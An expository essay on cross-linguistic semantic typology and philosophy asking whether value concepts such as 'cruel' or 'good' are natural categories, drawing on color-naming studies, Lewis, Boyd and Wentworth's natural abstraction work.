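# Cross-Linguistic Variation in Categories and Whether Value Concepts Are Natural

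## Words, concepts and the question of whether values are natural categories

Semantic typology compares how languages divide a domain of meaning into named categories. Research has mostly covered concrete domains such as color, kinship, space and the human body, and has found that some divisions recur around the world while others vary from one language to the next. English, for instance, has separate words for the hand and the arm, while Russian *ruka* covers both. Researchers can also compare value concepts such as good, cruel, fair or forbidden, which people use to evaluate things or to guide conduct. Some value concepts may be convergent categories, which unrelated communities arrive at independently, with much the same boundary or center. Others may be conventional, with a boundary that one community's history fixed and that could as easily have fallen elsewhere.

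Agreement between unrelated languages is evidence on this question because conventions that arise separately have no reason to match, so something else probably explains the agreement. The strength of the evidence depends on how easily the agreement could have arisen by chance. Suppose a domain allows $k$ equally likely divisions, and $n$ communities each settle on one independently. The probability that they all settle on the same one is $(1/k)^{n-1}$. With two possible divisions, that is 1 in 2 for two communities, so a match is very weak evidence, and 1 in 512 for ten. Real divisions are not equally likely, but the bigger problem is with $n$, because few communities have developed independently of all the others.

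### Word, concept, extension and concern

A claim that two languages agree about hands, or about fairness, could mean any of four things, none of which guarantees the others. Both languages might have a word for it. Speakers of both might have the concept, meaning they can single the thing out in thought whether or not they have a name for it. The words might have the same extension, meaning they apply to the same set of things. Or the two communities might care about the thing equally.

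Russian uses one word, *ruka*, for the hand and the arm, but its speakers still have the concept of a hand. They know which part of the *ruka* goes into a glove. Majid reports in *Comparing Lexicons Cross-Linguistically* that over a third of about 600 sampled languages, including Marathi, Hausa and Seri, also do not distinguish hand and arm with separate words.

Wierzbicka (2007), in *Bodies and their parts*, disputes that these languages lack a word for the hand. Wierzbicka treats words as the most reliable evidence for concepts, and holds that every community has a concept of hands. Polish *ręce* covers hands and arms together, so on this view it must have two meanings, one of which is "hands". Majid replies that this conflates concepts with word meanings. Every speaker may have a concept of the hand, but people have many concepts without words of their own. Majid also finds the two-meanings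 analysis inconsistent, because Wierzbicka gives the parallel Polish word for legs and feet, *nogi*, only one meaning. Both can grant that Polish speakers have the concept, but they disagree about how many meanings the word has.

Typologists can set this disagreement aside by using the term "colexify", which François (2008) proposed in *Semantic maps and the typology of colexification*. A language colexifies two distinct senses if it can express both with the same lexical form. Russian colexifies hand and arm, and one can record this without deciding whether *ruka* has one broad meaning or two narrow ones. The term caught on quickly, partly because it is notoriously hard to tell one word with several meanings from two words that happen to sound alike, especially in languages whose history is poorly known (*Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data*,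 2025).

Experiments can test more directly whether people's concepts match their words. *Précis of Universals and variation in language and thought*, by Carstensen, describes studies in which speakers of English, Dutch, Chichewa and Máíhɨki sorted pictures of spatial relations into piles. The four languages differ greatly in how finely their spatial words divide such scenes, yet speakers of all four made similarly fine piles, and the Chichewa and Máíhɨki speakers' piles fitted a universal model better than they fitted the categories of their own languages. Thought matches language more closely in the choice of a frame of reference, the system of coordinates people use to locate things. The frame that a community habitually uses in speech is the best predictor known of how its members do non-verbal tasks that involve locating things.

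A large vocabulary for something is sometimes a sign that speakers care about it, as with the cattle terms of East African herders, but it is a less reliable sign than many people assume. Majid cites the anthropologist Dell Hymes on the Yana of California, who had many words for baskets and acorns but also, for no apparent reason, many words for eyes and vision.

The same points apply to values. A community with no word for "fair" may still resent unequal shares, and two communities may each have a word that dictionaries translate as "honor" but use those words for quite different acts.

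### How typologists compare languages

To compare extensions, a researcher needs a way to describe the domain that doesn't depend on any of the languages being compared. *Semantic typology* (Moore, Donelson and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual procedure. The researcher first builds such a description, called an "etic grid", which classifies the possibilities along several dimensions, and then prepares stimuli to represent its cells. Color chips and household containers are the classic stimuli, but researchers also use drawings, video clips, other objects and even substances with a particular smell. Native speakers of each language name each item. The researcher then counts how often speakers give any two items the same name and uses those counts to draw a map that places items close together if they usually share a name.

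To study body-part words, researchers ask participants to color in the part of an outline drawing that a word names. The results often differ between words that dictionaries treat as equivalents, such as Japanese *ude* and Dutch *arm*. Huisman and colleagues describe a coloring study in which only one Japanese speaker included the hand in *ude*, whereas Dutch participants colored the hand for *arm*. English speakers also disagree among themselves, and Majid reports that about half of them included the hand in a similar task.

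Results of this kind have two limits. First, researchers learn only how speakers use a word for the situations in the stimuli. Moore and colleagues give the example of a bee that flies into a house. A speaker of Yucatec Maya would describe this with a verb that translates as "enter". But the verb more literally means "become inside", so it would also apply if somebody lowered a toy house over a motionless bee. A set of pictures that left out this second case would make the Yucatec and English verbs look more alike than they are.

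Second, researchers have to decide what belongs in the domain. Majid contrasts two early studies of taste words. The psychologist Charles Myers started from sweet, salty, sour and bitter and asked how various languages name them. The anthropologist Alexander Chamberlain started from the taste vocabulary of Algonkian languages and also found words for astringent, pungent, rancid and peppermint tastes. Anyone who studies moral vocabulary faces the same choice. A researcher who prepares only scenes of harm and unfairness may never find out that a community uses the same word for matters of table manners or ritual purity.

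Instead of doing fieldwork, researchers can use dictionaries and word lists, which cover far more languages but require trusting whoever compiled them. *Hand and Arm*, Brown's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures, classifies 617 languages, of which 228 have a single word for hand and arm and 389 have separate words. A language with one word for both counts as merging them even if it also has a special word for either. By that rule Polish should count as merging, and CLICS, a database of colexifications, lists *ręka* under both meanings, but Brown puts Polish with the languages that separate them. One such error hardly matters among 617 languages, but words for "wrong" are likely to cause more trouble because they are harder to define than words for "hand".

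### Galton's problem

In Brown's sample, seven of the eight Slavic and Baltic languages merge hand and arm, while 59 of the 60 languages native to Australia separate them. Related languages can inherit such a pattern from a common ancestor, so these counts can't be treated as independent cases. Russian and Czech, for example, both have the word *ruka* because both descend from an older language that had it. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who raised it in 1888 against a comparison of customs across societies. As *Parasites and politics* words his point, traits from a common source are "duplicate copies of the original". In the formula above, the true $n$ for the Slavic languages is therefore much closer to one than to seven.

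Neighboring languages pose the same difficulty even when they share no ancestor, because their speakers borrow from each other. A study of emotion words in 2,474 languages found that geographically closer language families group emotions more similarly. Kristen Lindquist, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Emotional Words Such as "Love" Mean Different Things in Different Languages* that trade, migration and conquest may have spread emotion concepts from one people to another.

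Grammar provides the best current measure of how much difference it makes to correct for shared ancestry and geography. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed universals of the form "if a language has X, it has Y". When they treated every language as independent, 174 held up, but only 89 did when they allowed for ancestry and geography. When they also required evidence that the two features had changed together as language families branched, 60 remained. About two thirds of the proposed universals therefore failed the strictest test, though Verkerk and colleagues take the remaining 60 as a sign that languages repeatedly change toward the same solutions. The proportion may differ for vocabulary.

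Researchers on values have been less careful. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) found in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* that only 8 percent of 50 highly cited articles on cultural values tried to correct for links between nations. Proximity and shared ancestry often explained more than half of the variation in the national measures they examined. When they reanalyzed twelve published correlations with proper controls, half became compatible with no relationship.

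One partial remedy is to count language families instead of languages. Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024), in *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, found that 255 language varieties from 37 families use one word for both hand and arm, which is too many families for common inheritance within a family to explain. Another remedy is to model the family tree explicitly, but this requires data from many languages, and fieldwork with stimuli is slow. The studies with the best evidence about word extensions therefore tend to have the fewest independent cases.

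Words within one language are not independent of each other either. According to *Lexibank, a public repository of standardized wordlists*, languages that use one word for hand and arm also tend strongly to use one word for foot and leg. If two languages match on both, the two matches provide less evidence than two independent matches would.

### Three sources of agreement

Once inheritance, borrowing and chance are ruled out, agreement between languages could still come from structure in the world, from human perception and psychology, or from practical needs that all people share.

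The body has examples of all three. Hand and arm are physically joined, as any observer could discover. Tjuka and colleagues found that in every language family they compared, words that cover two body parts most often cover parts that touch. Words that cover parts of similar shape, such as *kumu*, which means both head and knee in the Papuan language Manep, are mostly found in only one family. This fits the idea that physical structure leads languages to similar categories, although it does not force them to be the same. In Tidore, another Papuan language, the word for leg covers the foot and three quarters of the leg, stopping where, according to Majid, there is no visible boundary.

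Perception matters more for color and taste, where the similarities people notice depend partly on human eyes and tongues. As for practical needs, Brown argues that gloves and long sleeves make the hand stand out, so people in cold climates are more likely to name it separately. Near the equator, 170 of 328 languages use one word for hand and arm, compared with 60 of 292 farther away. Majid warns that this difference may be an artifact of which languages are in the sample, which is Galton's problem again.

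These explanations have different consequences for a nonhuman learner. A learner with no body or human senses, which only observes the world and tries to predict it, has a reason to form categories that track structure in the world, because those categories help any learner make predictions. (The natural abstraction hypothesis is the more general claim that a wide range of minds, human or artificial, will converge on the same summaries of the world.) But the learner has no such reason to adopt category boundaries that depend on human eyes or human clothing.

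It could still learn to draw that line with help. Majid describes an experiment by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper in which people with red-green color blindness sorted color chips and then color names. They placed red and green chips close together but arranged the names much as people with normal color vision did. Presumably they had learned the pattern they could not see from how other people talk.

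Two complications arise for values. First, human psychology is part of the world, so a learner that studied people closely might well discover what they find disgusting or unfair. It would then have an accurate category of things humans object to, without necessarily objecting to them itself. Second, some needs may not be specifically human. Any agents that have to cooperate may need to keep track of who breaks agreements. A machine could arrive at something like the concept of a promise because it shared that need, but a learner without the need would not.

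### Thin and thick evaluative words

Philosophers distinguish thin evaluative words, such as "good" and "wrong", which only evaluate, from thick ones, such as "cruel" and "brave", which also describe. Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and also says, roughly, that one person willingly made another suffer. A typologist can study the descriptive part by filming scenes with and without suffering, or with and without danger, and asking people which ones the word fits. No comparable set of scenes could cover everything that might be wrong, since almost any conduct could be, and a set limited to examples familiar to the researcher would presuppose the answer.

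Thick words also have more ways to match across languages by accident. François points out that English *straight* and French *droit* both mean "honest" as well as "in a straight line", and asks whether this link occurs in a few scattered languages, across Western Europe, or everywhere. English and French are related and spoken in neighboring countries, so this pair alone cannot answer the question. Thin words can match too easily, since two languages may both have a word for "good" while their speakers disagree about nearly everything it applies to.

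Training a machine on human judgments in effect teaches it, through examples, what a word applies to. If the boundary of "cruel" follows structure in the world, the machine may already have something close to the category, and a modest number of examples can be enough for it to identify which category people mean. If the boundary comes from human psychology or from one community's history, the machine can learn it only from people, and the result depends heavily on who supplies the examples and how many of the examples are borderline cases.

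## Theoretical arguments about what makes a concept natural

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed three main accounts of what makes a category follow structure in the world rather than the habits of its users. David Lewis, a metaphysician, relied on an objective ranking of properties. Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, relied on mechanisms that hold groups of features together. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, relies on whether observers who see different parts of the world could recover the same information. Only Boyd set out to give a theory of moral words, but all three accounts have consequences for them.

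### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous. On this usage any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so having a property in common doesn't make them alike. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of natural properties, which make the things that share them resemble each other and help explain what those things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. The property of being metallic is fairly natural, and "grue" is much less so. (Philosophers made up the word "grue". On one version, it applies to things first examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue.)

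Lewis used this ranking to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Hilary Putnam about how words refer to things. If the only constraint on what our words refer to is that our theories come out true, then almost any consistent theory can be made true of almost any world by reassigning the words. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that natural classes are better candidates for reference than unnatural ones. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language best balances the naturalness of what its words refer to against the truth of what its speakers say. Philosophers often call this idea reference magnetism.

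The idea covers thoughts as well as words. Lewis takes an example from Saul Kripke in which a person is doing sums. "Quaddition" gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 if any number exceeds some bound. If the person has never worked with a number that large, their past answers don't show which operation they intended. Lewis thinks they intended addition by default, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" and they would have to do something special to intend it. He treats desires in the same way. He thinks we should interpret people as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, the simple theory of words was only a way to introduce a fuller account, and Lewis thought it better to start with people's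 beliefs and desires and interpret their language afterwards.

Lewis doubted that humility, ripeness or even the colors are among the basic repeatable features of the world, so value concepts are unlikely to be perfectly natural. But cats and pencils aren't perfectly natural either. Lewis suggested that a class is less natural the longer the chain of definitions linking it to fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge. The chain is long for cats and far longer for a miscellaneous class. The chain for "cruel" would have to include definitions of pain and intention. Nobody can write it out, so it is hard to tell whether "cruel" is nearly as natural as "cat" or much less natural.

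Lewis also denied that people's psychology makes some properties more natural than others. If that's right, agreement between languages could be evidence that a category is natural but could not make it so. Some philosophers reject the idea that some properties are more natural than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a skeptical view on which people who rank properties this way are mistakenly projecting their own concerns onto the world.

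### Boyd on clusters of properties

Biological species are hard to place in a ranking of naturalness that starts from physics. The members of a species share many features, but often no feature belongs to all of them and to nothing else. Boyd argues that a species is still a real category, because mechanisms such as interbreeding and common descent cause these features to occur together. He calls such a category a homeostatic property cluster. It has borderline cases, and a definition sharp enough to exclude them would misdescribe it.

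In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) argues that moral goodness is also such a cluster, made up of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. Boyd thinks these goods tend to support each other, and that attitudes such as mutual respect and institutions such as democracy help keep them together. In Boyd's view, words like "good", "fair" and "just" usually correspond to real properties, and people learn more about those properties by investigation, much as chemists found out what water is.

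On Boyd's view, whether goodness is natural is partly an empirical question. If friendship and cooperation within a group often depend on hostility to outsiders, the goods support each other less than Boyd supposes, and the cluster may split into several. The mechanisms that hold the cluster together are psychological and social, so a mind that had never met people would have little reason to form the concept.

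### The natural abstraction hypothesis and natural latents

Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away from it. Predicting the speed of a sled requires a few summary quantities, not the position of every molecule. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides its hypothesis about such summaries into three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that is relevant far away; these summaries are the concepts of everyday thought and language; and a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same ones. If all three claims are also true of human values, developers might be able to align an AI system by locating its concept of those values.

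Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more precise result. Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob happens to use. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent fully explains the connection between the two sets. They call this condition mediation. Given the latent $\Lambda$, the two sets are independent:

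$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

A second condition, redundancy, holds if either set alone determines the latent, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. To see why in the exact case, suppose Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. Given the value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are always equal, because both are Alice's latent. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, so Bob can compute it from his own.

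Conversely, Alice has no such guarantee without redundancy. Bob might use all of $X_1$ as his latent, which satisfies mediation trivially because once we know $X_1$, nothing about it remains for $X_2$ to predict. He might equally use all of $X_2$. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to recover it from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone.

For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also approximately satisfies redundancy, because either batch alone is enough to estimate it to within about 0.03. If Bob has no concept of bias and only counts the heads in the first batch, Alice can still estimate the bias from his count. A count of 613 gives about 0.61. Now suppose Alice uses a latent that combines the bias with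 the result of the seventeenth flip in the first batch. This latent still satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because nobody could recover that flip from the second batch. If Bob tracked only the bias, he could not reconstruct Alice's new latent.

Wentworth and Lorell make the point about recovering the bias with two batches of 500 die rolls, and use the coin to show how the theorem applies when its conditions hold only approximately. They consider the median of a batch of flips, which is whichever of heads and tails came up more often. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has on average at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with 1 bit for complete uncertainty. Most of the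 uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

### Applying the test to "cruel"

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss moral words, but one can ask what their test would require of "cruel" if the two batches were detailed records of life in two unrelated communities, including what people do to each other and how others react. "Cruel" could not satisfy mediation by itself, because human communities have much else in common, such as hunger and illness. It doesn't have to, because by the theorem, any set of latents that together account for everything connecting the two records will determine every latent that satisfies redundancy. "Cruel" would therefore only need to satisfy redundancy, which means that one could recover its boundary from either record alone.

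Part of the boundary would probably pass, because either record would show that some people hurt others deliberately and that their victims fear and avoid them. But if one community condemns beating children and the other considers it proper discipline, one community's record doesn't reveal where the other draws the line, so this part of the boundary would fail, as the seventeenth flip does.

The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, which two people who each know only their own community may not do. It guarantees only that Bob's model contains the information. Bob need not have a word for it or care about it, and might never compute it. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument that minds will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the observations, so they expect systems with limited bandwidth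 to favor it. It also contains everything that one could learn from each set of observations separately, so it should suit systems that can't rely on any single input.

### What people value and "human values"

Wentworth distinguishes the things people value from the concept of "human values". Liberty might be a natural abstraction even if human values as a whole, including the trade-offs between liberty and other things, are not. Wentworth at first gave a probability of about 70 percent that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about, and later raised this to at least 85 percent, but was less certain about human values as such. Wentworth's rough test is whether people can usually grasp a concept from a few examples without a formal definition, and human values seemed to pass it. But people who share a culture may find this much easier than people who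 don't, and Wentworth has called wide cultural gaps the main kind of argument against the view that human values are a natural abstraction.

Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, also distinguishes a person's values, which are roughly what they feel drawn to when they imagine it, from goodness, which consists of the messages people spread about what others should value. Some of these messages, such as the rule against stealing, help people trust each other. Others, such as rules about nose-picking, come from disgust, and some mainly make children easier to manage. One commenter objected that people often absorb such messages completely, as when a twelve-year-old sincerely loves a style of dress that older teenagers made fashionable. Wentworth accepted that wants acquired this way can be part of a person's values. If the distinction is even roughly right, researchers who compare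 words for "good" are mainly comparing messages, and two languages could differ on goodness even if their speakers want much the same things.

### Unique and useful abstractions

Cultural differences don't refute every version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Maxwell suggested distinguishing two versions. According to the unique abstraction hypothesis, humans and AI systems will converge on one definitive natural abstraction. According to the useful abstraction hypothesis, there are several good abstractions, but few enough that an AI system that considers many possibilities will probably find ours. Polynesian sailors, for example, navigated with concepts that modern sailors would struggle to follow. This is evidence against the unique abstraction hypothesis, but both groups may still have drawn on the same small set of workable systems.

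The mathematics of natural latents is consistent with both versions. For a given pair of observation sets, any two natural latents carry the same information, so in effect there is at most one. But another pair may have a different natural latent or none, and two communities can attend to different parts of the world.

There may be many candidates for a natural concept of human values. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* suggests that this isn't necessarily a serious obstacle, because some candidates are more natural than others, and the most natural may be a minimal model of what they have in common. The author says they are not confident in the argument, and one commenter asked what anyone could use such a minimal model for. The question seems fair, since a core that every community shares could leave most disputed cases open.

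*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether convergence shows that a category exists in the world. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes partly because both have to move fast through water and partly because both have spines. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water with very different bodies. Learners may likewise converge on a concept because they have similar designs and face similar pressures, and diverge when either changes. The post raises this as a worry about the concept of good in language models. In the comments, one reader guessed that different kinds of agents would not robustly converge on "good" as humans know it. Another argued that human cultures converge on "good" because humans evolved as cooperative primates, but that intelligent social insects might not. A third replied that instincts determine what people are motivated to do, while concepts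 determine how they sort things, which would mean that shared instincts don't guarantee shared categories.

### The case against natural value concepts

Many people who write about AI safety think of human values as a collection of heuristics that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. It would be surprising if such a collection had a short description. But trees are also products of evolution, and they still seem to form a natural category. A category can also be easy to learn but hard to define, just as a cloud of points may have no exact edge but be described well by its center and spread. These replies work better for single concepts than for values as a whole. A learner might pick up "cruel" almost as readily as "tree" and still struggle to learn how much cruelty people will tolerate, and for what purposes. Values are also harder than trees to observe from outside.

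The philosopher John McDowell raised a different difficulty in 1981. He doubted that outsiders could always learn to apply a word like "cruel" to new cases by watching a community use it, if they didn't see the point of condemning what the community condemns. His reason was that the acts the word covers may have nothing in common that is visible without the community's evaluative outlook. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless at the descriptive level.

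Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that people learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in much the same way. That would be a mystery if the cases had no pattern in common. But Lewis's quaddition example shows that any set of examples fits many patterns, so learners who agree on new cases must all find the same pattern more natural than the rest. McDowell's supporters can say that the members of a community find the same pattern more natural because they share an outlook. In that case there is a pattern, but it depends on how the members react.

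If so, outsiders could also succeed by learning to predict the reactions without sharing them, much as the color-blind participants in Shepard and Cooper's experiment learned how color names relate. McDowell's argument would then mainly show what data outsiders need. They would probably do badly if they had only descriptions of acts. A record of how people react to those acts could let them do well, though perhaps only on cases similar to the recorded ones.

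Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a third argument, against Boyd's theory of how moral words refer. They imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" and "right" to evaluate and guide conduct, just as we do. On Earth, the property that causally regulates the use of these words concerns the consequences of acts, while on Moral Twin Earth it concerns duties. If causal regulation settles what a word refers to, the two peoples are talking about different things, and a person from Earth who calls an act right doesn't contradict someone from Moral Twin Earth who denies it. Most readers find this hard to accept, because the two seem to disagree. In Putnam's original Twin Earth case, where "water" names a different chemical, readers tend to accept that the two peoples mean different things by the word.

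*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* replies that critics usually overlook part of Boyd's theory. For Boyd, a term refers to a property only if the causal processes linking them tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. Causal regulation alone doesn't determine reference, so critics can't just stipulate that people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth refer to different things.

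Another reply uses reference magnetism. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, proposed that if one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, both peoples' words could refer to it even though they use the words differently. They would then disagree about the same property, and at least one of them would often be mistaken. This reply works only if rightness is natural enough to outweigh much of how people actually use the words. Lewis's account gives little reason to expect that, since it seems to take very long chains of definition to get from mass and charge to either consequences or duties. Defenders of this reply therefore probably need another measure of naturalness.

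One could also accept that the two peoples refer to different properties. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Sharon Street and sides with Timothy Williamson, who asks why two groups that don't disagree couldn't both be stating mind-independent truths. Boyd made a similar point in 1988. On this view, "good" could refer to a real property in every language, but a different one in each, so moral realism would not imply that languages converge.

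### What each view predicts about languages

On Lewis's account, words like "grue" should be rare in every language. But usage can outweigh naturalness, so the account implies little about the exact boundaries of a word's meaning. The magnetic reply to Moral Twin Earth is even harder to test with naming data. Its defenders can treat differences in what communities call "wrong" as mistakes about a shared subject, so even very wide variation would not refute them.

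If Boyd is right, languages should agree on central cases and vary on borderline ones, and they should agree most where the same mechanisms operate. A community whose institutions separate goods that occur together elsewhere should be more likely to have different words for them.

If the unique abstraction hypothesis is true, unrelated languages should have nearly the same categories. If the useful version is true, a small set of categories should recur across languages, with different languages having different ones from the set. Pure convention would produce no such set. Some theorists add that natural categories are convex, meaning that they contain everything between any two of their members, which would further limit the set.

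If values are a loose collection of evolved heuristics, languages should agree on the boundaries of value concepts wherever all humans share the heuristics, and those boundaries should be irregular. Agreement alone can't distinguish this view from the natural abstraction hypothesis, because all the speakers are human. A shared boundary that nobody could describe simply, except by reference to human reactions, would favor the heuristics view.

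McDowell's argument implies that communities with different outlooks may agree about familiar cases of a thick word but disagree about new ones. A researcher could test this by teaching outsiders a word from examples, with and without information about how the community reacts, and then asking them to apply it to new cases.

If Horgan and Timmons are right about how people interpret each other, translators match thin words such as "good" by their role in guiding conduct rather than by the things speakers apply them to. Dictionaries should then list a word for "good" in nearly every language, however much speakers disagree about which things are good.

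## Naming experiments with color chips and household containers

Speakers of more than a hundred languages have named the same color chips, and speakers of three have named the same set of bottles, jars and other containers. Because everyone in each study named identical items, researchers could measure how far the languages agree. Color categories largely converge across languages, while convention has a bigger role in names for containers.

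### Berlin and Kay's universal color terms

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay argued that the main color words in every language name categories from the same set of eleven, which English speakers call white, black, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. They showed speakers of 20 languages a chart of about 330 color chips and asked them to mark the best example of each word and the full range it covers. The best examples fell in nearly the same places whatever the language. The boundaries were much less consistent, and Berlin and Kay gave them little weight.

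They also drew on published descriptions of nearly 80 other languages to propose an order in which languages gain color words. As Levinson describes it in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms* (2001), a language with only two color words has one for white and one for black, and the third is always for red. Green and yellow come next, in either order, followed by blue, then brown, and finally purple, pink, orange and gray. Kay and others later revised the scheme to allow for broad categories, such as one that covers both green and blue.

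Berlin and Kay's evidence was thin. Kay and Regier (2003) acknowledge in *Resolving the question of color naming universals* that 17 of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, that most were represented by a single speaker, and that all the speakers lived around San Francisco and also knew English. Berlin and Kay had also judged by eye whether the best examples clustered, and people sometimes see clusters in randomly scattered points.

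### The World Color Survey

To meet these objections, researchers collected new data for the World Color Survey from speakers of 110 unwritten languages in small, nonindustrial societies. They interviewed about 25 speakers of each language where it was spoken, choosing monolingual speakers when possible. Each speaker named the colors of 330 chips, shown one at a time in a fixed random order. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from white through gray to black. The speaker then pointed out the best example of each color word.

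Kay and Regier used the survey to test whether color categories from different languages cluster more than chance would predict. They placed the chips in a three-dimensional space in which distance roughly matches how different two colors look, and represented each word by the average position of the chips that speakers gave that name. For each word $c$ in each language $l$, they found the nearest word $c^*$ in every other language $l^*$ and added up the distances:

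$$D = \sum_{l,\,l^*} \sum_{c \in l} \min_{c^* \in l^*} \text{distance}(c, c^*)$$

A low $D$ means the words cluster. To find out how low it would be by chance, Kay and Regier made 1,000 artificial versions of the survey. In each version, they rotated each language's categories together around the circle of hues, by a random angle chosen separately for each language. This kept the spacing of categories within a language but removed any reason for two languages to put them in the same place. The real survey's $D$ was lower than that of all 1,000 artificial versions.

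Random rotation breaks up inherited similarities as well as convergent ones, so this test doesn't solve Galton's problem. But the 110 languages belong to 45 families, which makes it hard to attribute the whole result to common ancestry. The survey's categories were also closer than chance to those in Berlin and Kay's original data. This held even when Kay and Regier left out the three languages in that sample from nonindustrial societies, so industrialization can't explain the agreement either.

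The best examples agree even more closely than the category centers. Regier, Kay and Cook (2005), in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, counted how many times all the speakers chose each chip as a best example. The whitest chip was chosen 2,048 times and the blackest 1,988. The other peaks were at yellow (752), red (668), green (351) and blue (253), all at or near the chips that English speakers choose. The peaks for green and blue are probably lower partly because most of the survey's languages have a single word for both.

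### Berinmo and the argument over boundaries

The psychologists Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff drew the opposite conclusion from Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five main color words. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* describes one Berinmo category that covers most of English green and blue, and another that covers parts of green, yellow and orange. Roberson's team found that Berinmo speakers were better at telling remembered colors apart when a Berinmo boundary separated them, but not when an English one did. English speakers showed the reverse pattern. The team also failed to replicate earlier evidence that the supposedly universal best examples of colors have a special role in how people think.

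They concluded that each language sets its own boundaries and that the best example of a word is just the middle of the resulting region. On their view, the main universal constraint is that color categories are convex, which by itself allows them to fall almost anywhere.

Regier and colleagues compared the survey with Berlin and Kay's data and found that the best examples were about 12 percent closer together than the category centers. This suggests that best examples are not only the middles of categories, since they would then agree across languages no better than the middles do. The researchers also pointed out that the chips Roberson's team used included none of the six peaks, so Berinmo speakers couldn't have chosen them. The speakers' choices for red, yellow and green still peaked one chip away from the survey's. Yaminahua, a language of Peru, has category boundaries similar to Berinmo's.

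Regier and colleagues then tried to predict boundaries from best examples. Their model centers a bell-shaped distribution on each best example and gives every chip the name of the distribution that is highest there. With five best examples, and five widths fitted to the Berinmo data, it named 90 percent of the chips correctly. That isn't very impressive for a model with five adjustable numbers, so they ran a harder test. They kept the fitted widths for black, white and red, dropped yellow and green, and applied the model to four West African languages that have only those three categories. It named 84 to 90 percent of the chips correctly, although the boundaries in these languages look nothing like those in Berinmo.

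Color boundaries vary across languages, but they seem to follow fairly closely from which best examples a language uses. The model can't explain why Berinmo has five categories and the West African languages three, so convention or local need may play a part. Regier and colleagues also accept that boundaries affect how people remember colors.

Whether best examples determine the categories, rather than the reverse, is less clear. Abbott, Griffiths and Regier (2016), in *Focal colors across languages are representative members of color categories*, predicted each category's best example from its full range. A general statistical model of how well a sample represents a group made these predictions well across 112 languages. Best examples might therefore depend on the shape of the category, as Roberson's team held, and still fall in similar places across languages because the categories are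 similar.

### A language that leaves many colors unnamed

Berlin and Kay's theory assumes that a language's basic color words together cover every color. Levinson tested this assumption on Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea, where people speak Yélî Dnye, a language with no known relatives and no general word for color. Speakers refer to white and red with doubled forms of words for a white cockatoo and a red parrot. They describe most other colors by comparison, for example to fresh leaves or the sea.

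Levinson asked seven speakers of Yélî Dnye to name the survey's 330 chips. On average they had no description for about 40 percent of the colored ones, even though he accepted phrases such as "not really red". The share left unnamed ranged from 24 percent for the most fluent speaker to 72 percent for the least fluent. By the usual criteria, the language has at most three basic color words, for white, black and red. The theory predicts that these words should together cover every color, with "black" including dark greens and blues. But the speakers applied their "black" word to only 13 chips on average and refused to extend it even when Levinson pressed them.

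The best examples also varied more than usual. The chips that speakers called "really" the color of fresh leaves were a much darker green than most of the world's speakers choose, because leaves in the rainforest are dark. Levinson concludes that some colors stand out to everyone, but that a community also has to settle on a word before its members agree on the best example. If that applies beyond color, languages may agree only on concepts that people in each community talk about often.

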